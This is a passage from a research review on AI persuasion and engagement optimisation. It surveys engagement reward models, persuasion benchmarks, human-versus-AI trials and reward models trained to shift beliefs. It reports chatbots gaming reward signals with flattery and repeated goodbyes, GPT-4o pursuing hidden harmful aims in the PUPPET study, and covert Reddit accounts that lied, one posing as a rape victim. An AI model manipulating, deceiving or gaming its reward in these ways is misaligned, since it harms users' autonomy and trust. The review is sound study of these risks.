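Engagement signals can also conflict. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Users did this for only about 1 reply in 1,000, but those who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. The researchers combined the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions that gave the heart score different weights.

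In a live test, the lower-weight version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the higher-weight version got 28% more. Both became more cheerful. The higher-weight version also scored 16% lower on helpfulness and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the user had shown no sign of leaving. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Chai's label for continued conversation would probably have pushed a chatbot in the opposite direction.

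*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trials, which involved Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions of the underlying model for a week each, against the version then in use. Seven raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much each user used them.

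These trials compared whole versions, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward models. Letting the characters generate images on request, for example, raised breadth by 1.7%. Users would presumably welcome some of the other changes. Over the project, the characters refused fewer harmless requests and stuck more closely to the personalities users had written for them.

### Can stated preferences replace behavioural data?

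Of these cases, Meta's characters come closest to using an approval model for engagement. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. They also built reward models from user behaviour but judged these unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a chatbot could raise its score by producing more of both. The share of positive reactions also varies between topics such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict reactions well from the topic rather than the quality of the reply.

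Meta therefore used behavioural scores only to help select good replies as training examples. Chai's success with behavioural labels is consistent with this, since Chai also used them only to select replies. Picking the best of four replies leaves little room to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

People's stated judgements can thus serve as a target for increasing engagement when a company asks them about engagement, but it is less clear that ordinary approval would work. Chai's star ratings are closer to ordinary approval, and they worked poorly. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars made conversations 9–10% longer, and one that predicted the top rating of four stars had no clear effect. A model that predicted whether the user would keep talking made conversations 51% longer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ratings, because they were much scarcer and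 84% of them were four stars. None of these trials used a general-purpose approval model of the kind that developers publish, so it is unclear how well one would work.

An engagement model may also go out of date quickly. When Nie and colleagues tested their reward models on later batches of annotators' live conversations with the characters, the models predicted the preferred reply only 50–55% of the time. After training on a new batch, they were right 61–67% of the time on that batch. Chai's reward model also worked on another chatbot, but an old engagement model will probably do worse on a very different product.

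General-purpose language models don't easily replace behavioural data either. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded 44,226 choices by Xbox players in AI-generated stories, usually from four options. Given a player's earlier choices, GPT-5 predicted the next one correctly 34.2% of the time, while always guessing the most popular option was correct 36.4% of the time. That rule relied on other players' choices, the kind of data that a company with many users has and an outsider lacks. Xu and colleagues released their data for research on personalisation, but warned that such methods could also be used for addictive design.

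### What clicks and long chats measure

Chai and Meta assigned people at random in their main trials, so the AI systems, rather than differences between users, caused the extra clicks and messages. Getting someone to click is a small act of persuasion in the broad sense, but it needn't change their beliefs. Someone may click on an advert for running shoes because they already wanted a pair, or because the text left out the price.

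Longer chats may not benefit the user either. People may talk to a character for longer because they enjoy it or because they are lonely. Retention is somewhat better evidence that users value the product, since they have had time to think about it, but people also return to habits they would like to break. To find out whether users benefited, the companies would have needed to ask them how they felt about the time they had spent, or compare their wellbeing with that of people who had used the app less.

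The trials didn't measure opinions either. Chai's rule labels nearly all of a chatbot's replies as successes when a user argues with it for an hour about a congestion charge, even if the user's view doesn't change. A single reply that changes the user's mind is labelled a failure if the conversation ends there.

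## How is AI persuasion measured, and what do the benchmarks miss?

Researchers measure AI persuasion in several ways, because clicks and chat length can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Some compare people's opinions before and after a conversation. Others collect ratings of how persuasive a text seems, have the AI try to persuade a simulated listener, count donations, or test whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion when told to.

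### Changes in people's opinions

The most direct test of AI persuasion is a controlled experiment. People rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again, while a control group does something unrelated instead of talking to the chatbot. The score is the difference between the two groups' answers. The control group lets researchers account for changes that would happen anyway, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

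Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, a chatbot conversation about letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points. The human video on that issue failed to display, so the researchers compared the chatbots with the result of an earlier video study, about 6 points after they adjusted for differences between the participants.

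These figures measure support as yes or no. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts as a full convert, though the same person might move only 10 or 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A 20-point result in one study may therefore reflect no more persuasion than a 10-point result in another.

The main weakness of these experiments is their setting. Researchers pay people to read the chatbot's arguments and usually ask for their opinion minutes later. Participants also may not know that the chatbot has instructions to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants this before the chat and showed them the exact instructions. The disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 British policy issues, while a simple label had little effect.

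### Ratings and simulated listeners

Ratings are quicker to collect. OpenAI had models write replies in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Contractors rated the replies, and GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human replies, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). But a rating only records what people think of a message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) warns that such ratings may overestimate persuasion, partly because people give socially desirable answers. For example, a smoker may rate an anti-smoking leaflet as highly effective but carry on smoking.

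A language model can also play the listener. AI-LieDar, a benchmark for lying, uses 2,160 simulated conversations to examine how models trade off achieving a goal against telling the truth. Simulation is cheap, and it lets researchers test lies and emotional pressure that no ethics board would allow them to try on people. But the simulated listener's reactions are only a prediction of how a person would react. A persuader may score well with arguments that work only on language models, and researchers would have to test those arguments on people to find out.

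### Donations and refusals

Some tests measure what people do. PersuasionForGood, described in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), contains 1,017 text conversations in which one online worker tried to persuade a second to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. The score is whether the second worker donated and how much.

A donation is more concrete than an opinion, but the sums are tiny and a person may give to be polite. It is also hard to tell what caused the donation. An early analysis of 252 of the conversations tested ten strategies and found that only one, providing information about the donation, had a statistically significant link with donating. Even if none of the strategies had an effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, and the analysis did not correct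 for this.

A model that can persuade may still refuse to do it. PersuSafety gives models persuasion tasks, simulates the conversations, and records whether the model refuses and, if it doesn't, which unethical strategies it uses. Since the listeners are simulated, the results can't show whether those strategies would work on real people. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the request. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots agreed to persuade in every conversation, presumably because arguing about the minimum wage doesn't look harmful. A model could therefore refuse to help with an obvious scam but still run a large political campaign for anyone who asked.

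### PUPPET: do manipulative tactics predict belief change?

Many benchmarks look for manipulative tactics in the text of a conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tactics found in a conversation predict how far a person's beliefs will move. Their dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice.

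Each participant chose a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. The participant then exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with the chatbot and rated the belief again.

Shen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six versions of the chatbot. Two had a harmful hidden aim, such as making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot, two had a hidden aim meant to benefit people, and two had no hidden aim. All four versions with hidden aims were instructed to use manipulative tactics. In each pair, one version tailored its replies to a profile of the participant. The researchers checked a sample of the conversations and found that GPT-4o had pursued the aims it was given, including the harmful ones. They told participants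 about the hidden aims afterwards.

GPT-4o then scored all the conversations using prompts from existing benchmarks. The table shows how closely those scores correlated with the size of the belief shift, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Correlation with size of belief shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 (PersuSafety) | 0.137 |
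| Any unethical strategy (PersuSafety) | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness (average) | −0.021 |
| Lying (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation in court (CLAIM) | 0.039 |
| Mental manipulation (MentalManip) | −0.022 |

Only the general persuasiveness rating had a detectable relationship with belief shift, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief shift. A detector can still be useful for its original purpose, because lies are worth catching even when nobody believes them. But a company that reduced the number of manipulative tactics its detector found couldn't assume its chatbot had become less influential.

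The comparison disadvantaged the detectors. It used the absolute size of each shift, so a person whom the chatbot had annoyed into disagreeing counted the same as one it had persuaded. Individual shifts also varied widely around a median close to zero, and some of that variation must come from people placing the slider slightly differently the second time.

Shen and colleagues next gave four language models each conversation and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. A belief-change model performs the same task, but none of the four had been trained specifically for it. The predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o doing best. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores made little difference for three of the models but raised DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42.

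These correlations are well above chance, but the predictions were poor. GPT-4o missed the second rating by 14.3 points on average. Ratings shifted by nearly 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have missed by that much, which is still less than Llama-3.1-70B's average error of 16.6. Part of the correlation may come from the first rating, because someone who starts at 5 has little room to go down and plenty to go up.

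The errors are also a problem for tests with simulated listeners. Llama and Gemini overestimated how far people would move towards a belief, and GPT-4o slightly underestimated it, so a persuader's score could depend on which model played the listener.

### AI against human persuaders

Early comparisons found AI and people about equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the difference were real, the average person in the AI groups would have moved further than about 51% of people in the human groups, against 50% for no difference.

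That average combines very different tests. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the AI persuaders ranged from GPT-3 writing short messages to Claude Sonnet 3.7 holding conversations. Seven of the twelve comparisons used one-off texts, and two measured only how effective the messages seemed. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. The model, format and topic together accounted for 82% of this variation, but several factors combined can fit just twelve comparisons well by chance.

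Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger opponents. The team, based partly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the opinion experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI.

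The human side had a lot of help. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a rematch, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Belief shift beyond control group (points out of 100) |
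|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In the experiments with online workers and debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

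In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Both figures are weak evidence about larger gifts, and the canvassers had to type rather than speak to people in person.

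Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

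### Speed and volume

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it can deliver in a short time. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write about 55 words per reply and wait as long as a debater would. The unrestricted AI had beaten the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted version tied with them.

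The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up.

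The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Judging by the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report, the coached debaters made four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. The restriction also changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants enjoyed talking to the restricted AI less and felt less understood by it, although its ratings for argument strength and how much people learned fell by more.

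Chen and colleagues told some chatbots to persuade by giving information, using the prompt that had worked best in a political study with 76,977 responses. The prompt made little difference overall. It slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but reduced GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter. This doesn't refute the explanation based on volume, because a model told to give information may not use it well. But it means that a benchmark using one prompt for every model may underestimate some of them.

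### Why is there so little visible persuasion outside studies?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very few cases of political campaigns or governments getting noticeable results from AI persuasion, though such results would be expected if AI can out-persuade champion debaters. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and acknowledged that these weren't very effective. One campaign had chatbots text voters, but only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three people per thousand contacted. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which Tadepalli also cites, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

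Some of this evidence is weak. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI adverts, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that AI persuasion wasn't moving voters. But a party's adverts can help it even in an election where it does worse than expected. The largest effects in the studies also came from conversations, not adverts. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, before most of the models that beat the debaters existed. Searches for fake accounts online will also mostly find the clumsy ones.

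The argument about attention is stronger. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On these figures, AI saves a campaign only about a quarter to a half of the total, even though a chatbot may be far cheaper to run than a team of canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

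*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

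One reply is that experiments can also underestimate AI, because researchers have to behave ethically. In a covert study that Linch describes, researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView itself. Its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds, well above the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch argues that malicious persuaders in the real world would be just as dishonest. However, the two percentiles measure different things, and people who post on that forum have already asked for counterarguments. The study is therefore better evidence that laboratory tests underestimate AI's persuasive skill than that AI can get people to listen. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and places current AI between a typical person and a typical professional persuader.

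Another reply is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, so a company that runs one wouldn't need to knock on doors or buy adverts to influence them. Kalla's experiment tested something close to this, but its chatbot could argue only when one economic policy came up, so the small effect may be partly due to a lack of opportunities. In PUPPET, people chose to ask about investing or loneliness, and the chatbot's hidden aim concerned the same subject. A shopping assistant gets a similar opportunity in almost every conversation, so Kalla's result is a poor guide to how much such an assistant could influence what people buy.

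## Can a reward model make an AI better at changing minds?

A reward model can make a chatbot more persuasive if it was trained on data from people whose opinions researchers measured. The most direct evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments tested how well 19 language models could persuade people in the UK on 707 political positions. The second and third also tested a belief-change model, a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's stated opinion.

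The researchers trained this reward model on belief change, not approval. Its results show what a developer can do with tens of thousands of before-and-after opinion measurements, but not whether a model trained on which replies people like would work too.

### From opinion surveys to a reward model

Each participant answered three questions about a policy, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered the same questions again after 2 to 10 turns with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. The control group chatted about a harmless subject, such as cats or dogs. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

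The training data consisted of 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. The article describes these as conversations with GPT-4o. But according to the sample sizes in its supplement, GPT-4o held only about 33,000 persuasive conversations in that experiment, so the data must have included other conversations.

The researchers cut every conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on). They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. Like Chai's engagement model, this model predicts an outcome directly instead of learning from pairs.

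The copy of GPT-4o also learned to predict the person's next message, whether they had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. Some of these resemble approval, but the researchers used only the prediction of persuasion to choose replies. They included the others to stop the model from memorising its training data.

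The labels were coarse because the researchers measured opinions only at the start and end of each conversation. If someone's opinion moved by 15 points over seven turns, all seven partial conversations had the same label, even if a single reply had caused the whole change. The reward model had to compare thousands of conversations to learn which replies helped.

In the later experiments, the reward model chose every reply by best-of-n selection, from 12 candidates in the second and 20 in the third. Suppose a participant objects to the emissions target because their heating bill has doubled. One candidate might sympathise, another might explain why gas prices rose, and a third might describe a grant for insulation. The chatbot sends the reply that the reward model predicts will lead to the most persuasive conversation.

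### How much more persuasive did the chatbots become?

The second experiment was the fairest test. It used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which Hackenburg and colleagues first trained for ordinary conversation. They then compared four versions of each model: one with no persuasion training, one with the reward model, one trained to imitate persuasive conversations, and one with both.

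The reward model added 2.32 points to the belief shift (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75), almost a third of the 7.3 points the models produced without it. For comparison, training a model with ten times as much computation adds about 1.6 points, by the study's estimate.

Imitation added only 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and combining it with the reward model gave no extra benefit. To choose conversations to imitate, the researchers predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and personal characteristics such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people moved furthest beyond the prediction. Many of those people would probably have moved after talking to any competent chatbot, so the model may have been copying lucky conversations as much as persuasive ones. The reward model was trained on the same noisy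 data, but it could learn by comparing successful conversations with unsuccessful ones.

The table shows how far each chatbot shifted people's beliefs, in points. The figures for individual models have margins of error of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points.

| Chatbot | Experiment | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
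| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The smaller Llama gained the most, about 51%, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive AI and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models. The experiment only partly supports this. Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, but the reward model that chose its replies from 12 candidates at every turn was a fine-tuned GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could cut off a customer who used it this way. A small, freely available belief-change model might work nearly as well, but the study didn't test one.

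The commercial models gained much less, about 0.63 points on average across both experiments. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had post-trained differently were 3.5 points apart. The second experiment found no gain, but it had only about 4,000 participants on these models, too few to rule out the 0.8-point gain that the third experiment found.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. If all 20 candidates make much the same argument, picking the best one changes little. The procedure also limited the choice, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same instruction, such as to tell stories or to cite evidence. The reward model could pick the best story but couldn't switch from stories to evidence. The researchers therefore regard their result as a lower bound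 on what a belief-change model could achieve.

Averages also don't show whose opinions the reward model changed. When Rand (2025), who co-wrote the study, announced it on a mailing list, the researcher Thomas Costello asked whether the training had "squeezed extra juice out of ready-to-be-persuaded people" or had found messages that work on everyone. Random assignment means that the groups with and without the reward model contained similar numbers of easily persuaded people, so the extra persuasion was real. But it could have come mostly from those people, which would make the reward model less useful to a campaign trying to convert its opponents.

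### Do more facts explain the gain?

Hackenburg and colleagues think these methods persuade mainly by putting more checkable factual claims into a conversation. Their best evidence comes from randomly assigning each conversation one of eight prompts for the chatbot. The plainest was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which produced a shift of 8.3 points. A prompt to give facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain prompt: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the person's views and listens.

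Prompts that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar link in the later experiments against debaters and canvassers.

The reward model also increased the number of claims, by 1.15 per conversation for the two Llama models. But at 0.3 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Even at 0.5 points per claim, three-quarters of the gain would be unexplained. Extra claims would also explain little of the gain for the commercial models in the third experiment, where the reward model added 0.32 claims and 0.8 points.

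The rate of 0.3 comes from comparing prompts and may not apply exactly to replies selected by the reward model, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the reward model also selected for something other than the number of claims. For example, it may have favoured facts that answered the objection the person had just raised. Participants who talked to the Llama models with the reward model did say they had learned more, by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale.

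The study's estimates are compatible with this. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all its combinations of model, prompt and training, and for 75% among commercial models.

### The cost in accuracy

The reward model made the Llama models slightly less accurate. The share of their claims rated more true than false in fact-checking fell by 2.22 percentage points, or about one claim in 45. Commercial models showed no significant drop. Imitation raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.89 points but did not make them noticeably more persuasive.

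These figures rely on a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' ratings. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.67, so this is close agreement for the task.

The fact-giving prompt reduced accuracy much more than the reward model did. With that prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. If false claims are what persuade people, a belief-change model would tend to select for them, and filtering them out would make the AI less persuasive.

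To test whether inaccurate claims make an AI more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary fact-giving prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not increase persuasion. Estimated persuasion was 0.73 points lower, with a confidence interval from −1.74 to 0.28. Across the study's other conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasion, not its cause.

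The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, because Llama barely followed the instruction to make things up. About a quarter of its claims were already inaccurate, and the instruction added only one more false claim in every 40. The test therefore provides little evidence about a model that lies often and well.

*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, offers a possible explanation for the loss of accuracy. A chatbot trying to produce as many facts as possible may use up the reliable ones and start adding weaker material. If so, a model that knows more should be able to make more claims before its accuracy suffers, and there is some sign of this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, researchers tested a newer chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and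 colleagues' study, and fact-checking rated 95.7% of them as accurate. This was only one model, and nobody had trained it against a belief-change score, but the result suggests that the drop in accuracy Hackenburg and colleagues saw in 2025 isn't an unavoidable consequence of persuasion.

### Personal details added little

Many people worry that AI will study a person and find the argument most likely to work on them. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the reward model extra information about half of the participants, including their initial opinion, their reasons for it, and details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. About half of the reward model's training conversations had included similar profiles.

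With this information, the reward model's choices were 0.35 to 0.94 points more persuasive, depending on the chatbot and whether it had also been trained by imitation. Across every form of personalisation in the study, including putting the person's views in the prompt, the average gain was 0.43 points.

This measures what a profile adds to a conversation in which the chatbot can already adapt to what the person says. Someone who objects to a policy because of their heating bill, for example, has already revealed a good deal about themselves. Costello found the small effect surprising and suggested that many participants may not have had firm opinions to target, partly because the researchers had chosen issues with moderate public support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), however, describes earlier research in which messages tailored to a person's psychological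 profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. It also notes that most work on AI persuasion has concerned public policy and used participants from the US and UK. Personal details might matter more when a chatbot is selling something or giving advice about a relationship.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the settings predicted to be most persuasive, then looked at the opinions people reported. The average shift was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% normally. The reward model was only one contributor to these figures,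 and a small one for the commercial models.

### How far the result extends

The participants were paid members of an online survey panel who had agreed to talk to a chatbot about whichever issue the researchers assigned. Weighting the results to match the UK population by age, sex and education hardly changed the study's estimates of how persuasion grows with model size. But weighting can't correct for the artificial setting. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests it matters a great deal.

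The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up a month after the first experiment, participants who had talked to GPT-4o retained 36–42% of the original shift. That is a fairly durable change for a nine-minute conversation. But the follow-up took place before the reward model existed, so nobody knows whether the extra 2.32 points last.

The reward model's gain might not last, because in the same follow-up a similar-sized advantage of conversation over a written message had nearly disappeared after a month. Some participants had read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. Immediately afterwards, the conversation had moved opinions by 8.8 points and the message by 6.1. A month later, the figures were 3.2 and 3.0.

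Copying the work would also take some effort, because the team published its code and summary data but kept the conversations private to protect participants. Anyone who wants this kind of reward model has to run their own large survey or find a substitute for human participants.

### Rewarding each reply with a simulated listener

Later researchers have mostly chosen the substitute, simulated listeners, which are cheap enough for reinforcement learning. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning in simulated persuasion markedly improved the scores of even fairly small models. A simulated listener can also provide a reward after each reply, which Hackenburg and colleagues lacked. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), a chatbot asking for charitable donations earns reward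 whenever the listener moves closer to giving and loses some if the listener changes their mind.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea furthest. Its simulator, PersuArena, gives each listener a hidden personality and a reason for resisting. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped to pioneer. The doctor distrusts administrators and is hiding two complications that his protocol caused last year. The persuader knows none of this and has to find a way round it.

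After each exchange, the training program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the simulated listener. They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is being persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The program reads the probabilities that the listener would answer "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy so that the questions don't affect the conversation. The reward for a reply is:

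belief = average over the three questions of (probability of "yes" − probability of "no")

reward = (belief after the reply − belief before it) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager wanted a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing the result. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scientist's belief was still close to −1 after an opening question and a general argument. The manager then proposed a 30-day plan with no forms or committees. Belief rose to 0.45, which gave that reply a reward of 0.72. The manager's next reply let the scientist set the terms and received a further reward of 0.24, and the scientist agreed on the next turn. A reward given only at the end couldn't have shown which reply changed the scientist's mind.

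These rewards always add up to half the total change in belief, so the persuader can't earn more by dragging out the conversation. Liu and colleagues added a larger reward for the final decision, ranging from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. They also added a score for good strategy, given by another language model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on this mixture and tested it on 120 new scenarios.

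| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extra training | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, belief rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, decision and strategy rewards only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, all rewards | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

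The belief rewards helped only in moderation. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on these rewards, full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%, although listeners' final beliefs were just as favourable. Asking about the listener's concerns earned the most belief reward but had no clear effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, increased acceptance the most but earned the least belief reward. The persuader trained with the doubled weight had apparently learned to make listeners feel understood without getting them to agree. Each weight had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

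Liu and colleagues did not test the trained model on people. They did test it on two simulated listeners that weren't used in its training, and it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of 60 scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. It had therefore learned more than the quirks of one listener. But all the listeners followed the same written rules, which told them to accept a reasonable request once the persuader had resolved every concern and to end the conversation if the persuader kept repeating the same points. The model's own instructions included similar advice. It may have partly learned how to satisfy those rules, which real people don't follow reliably.

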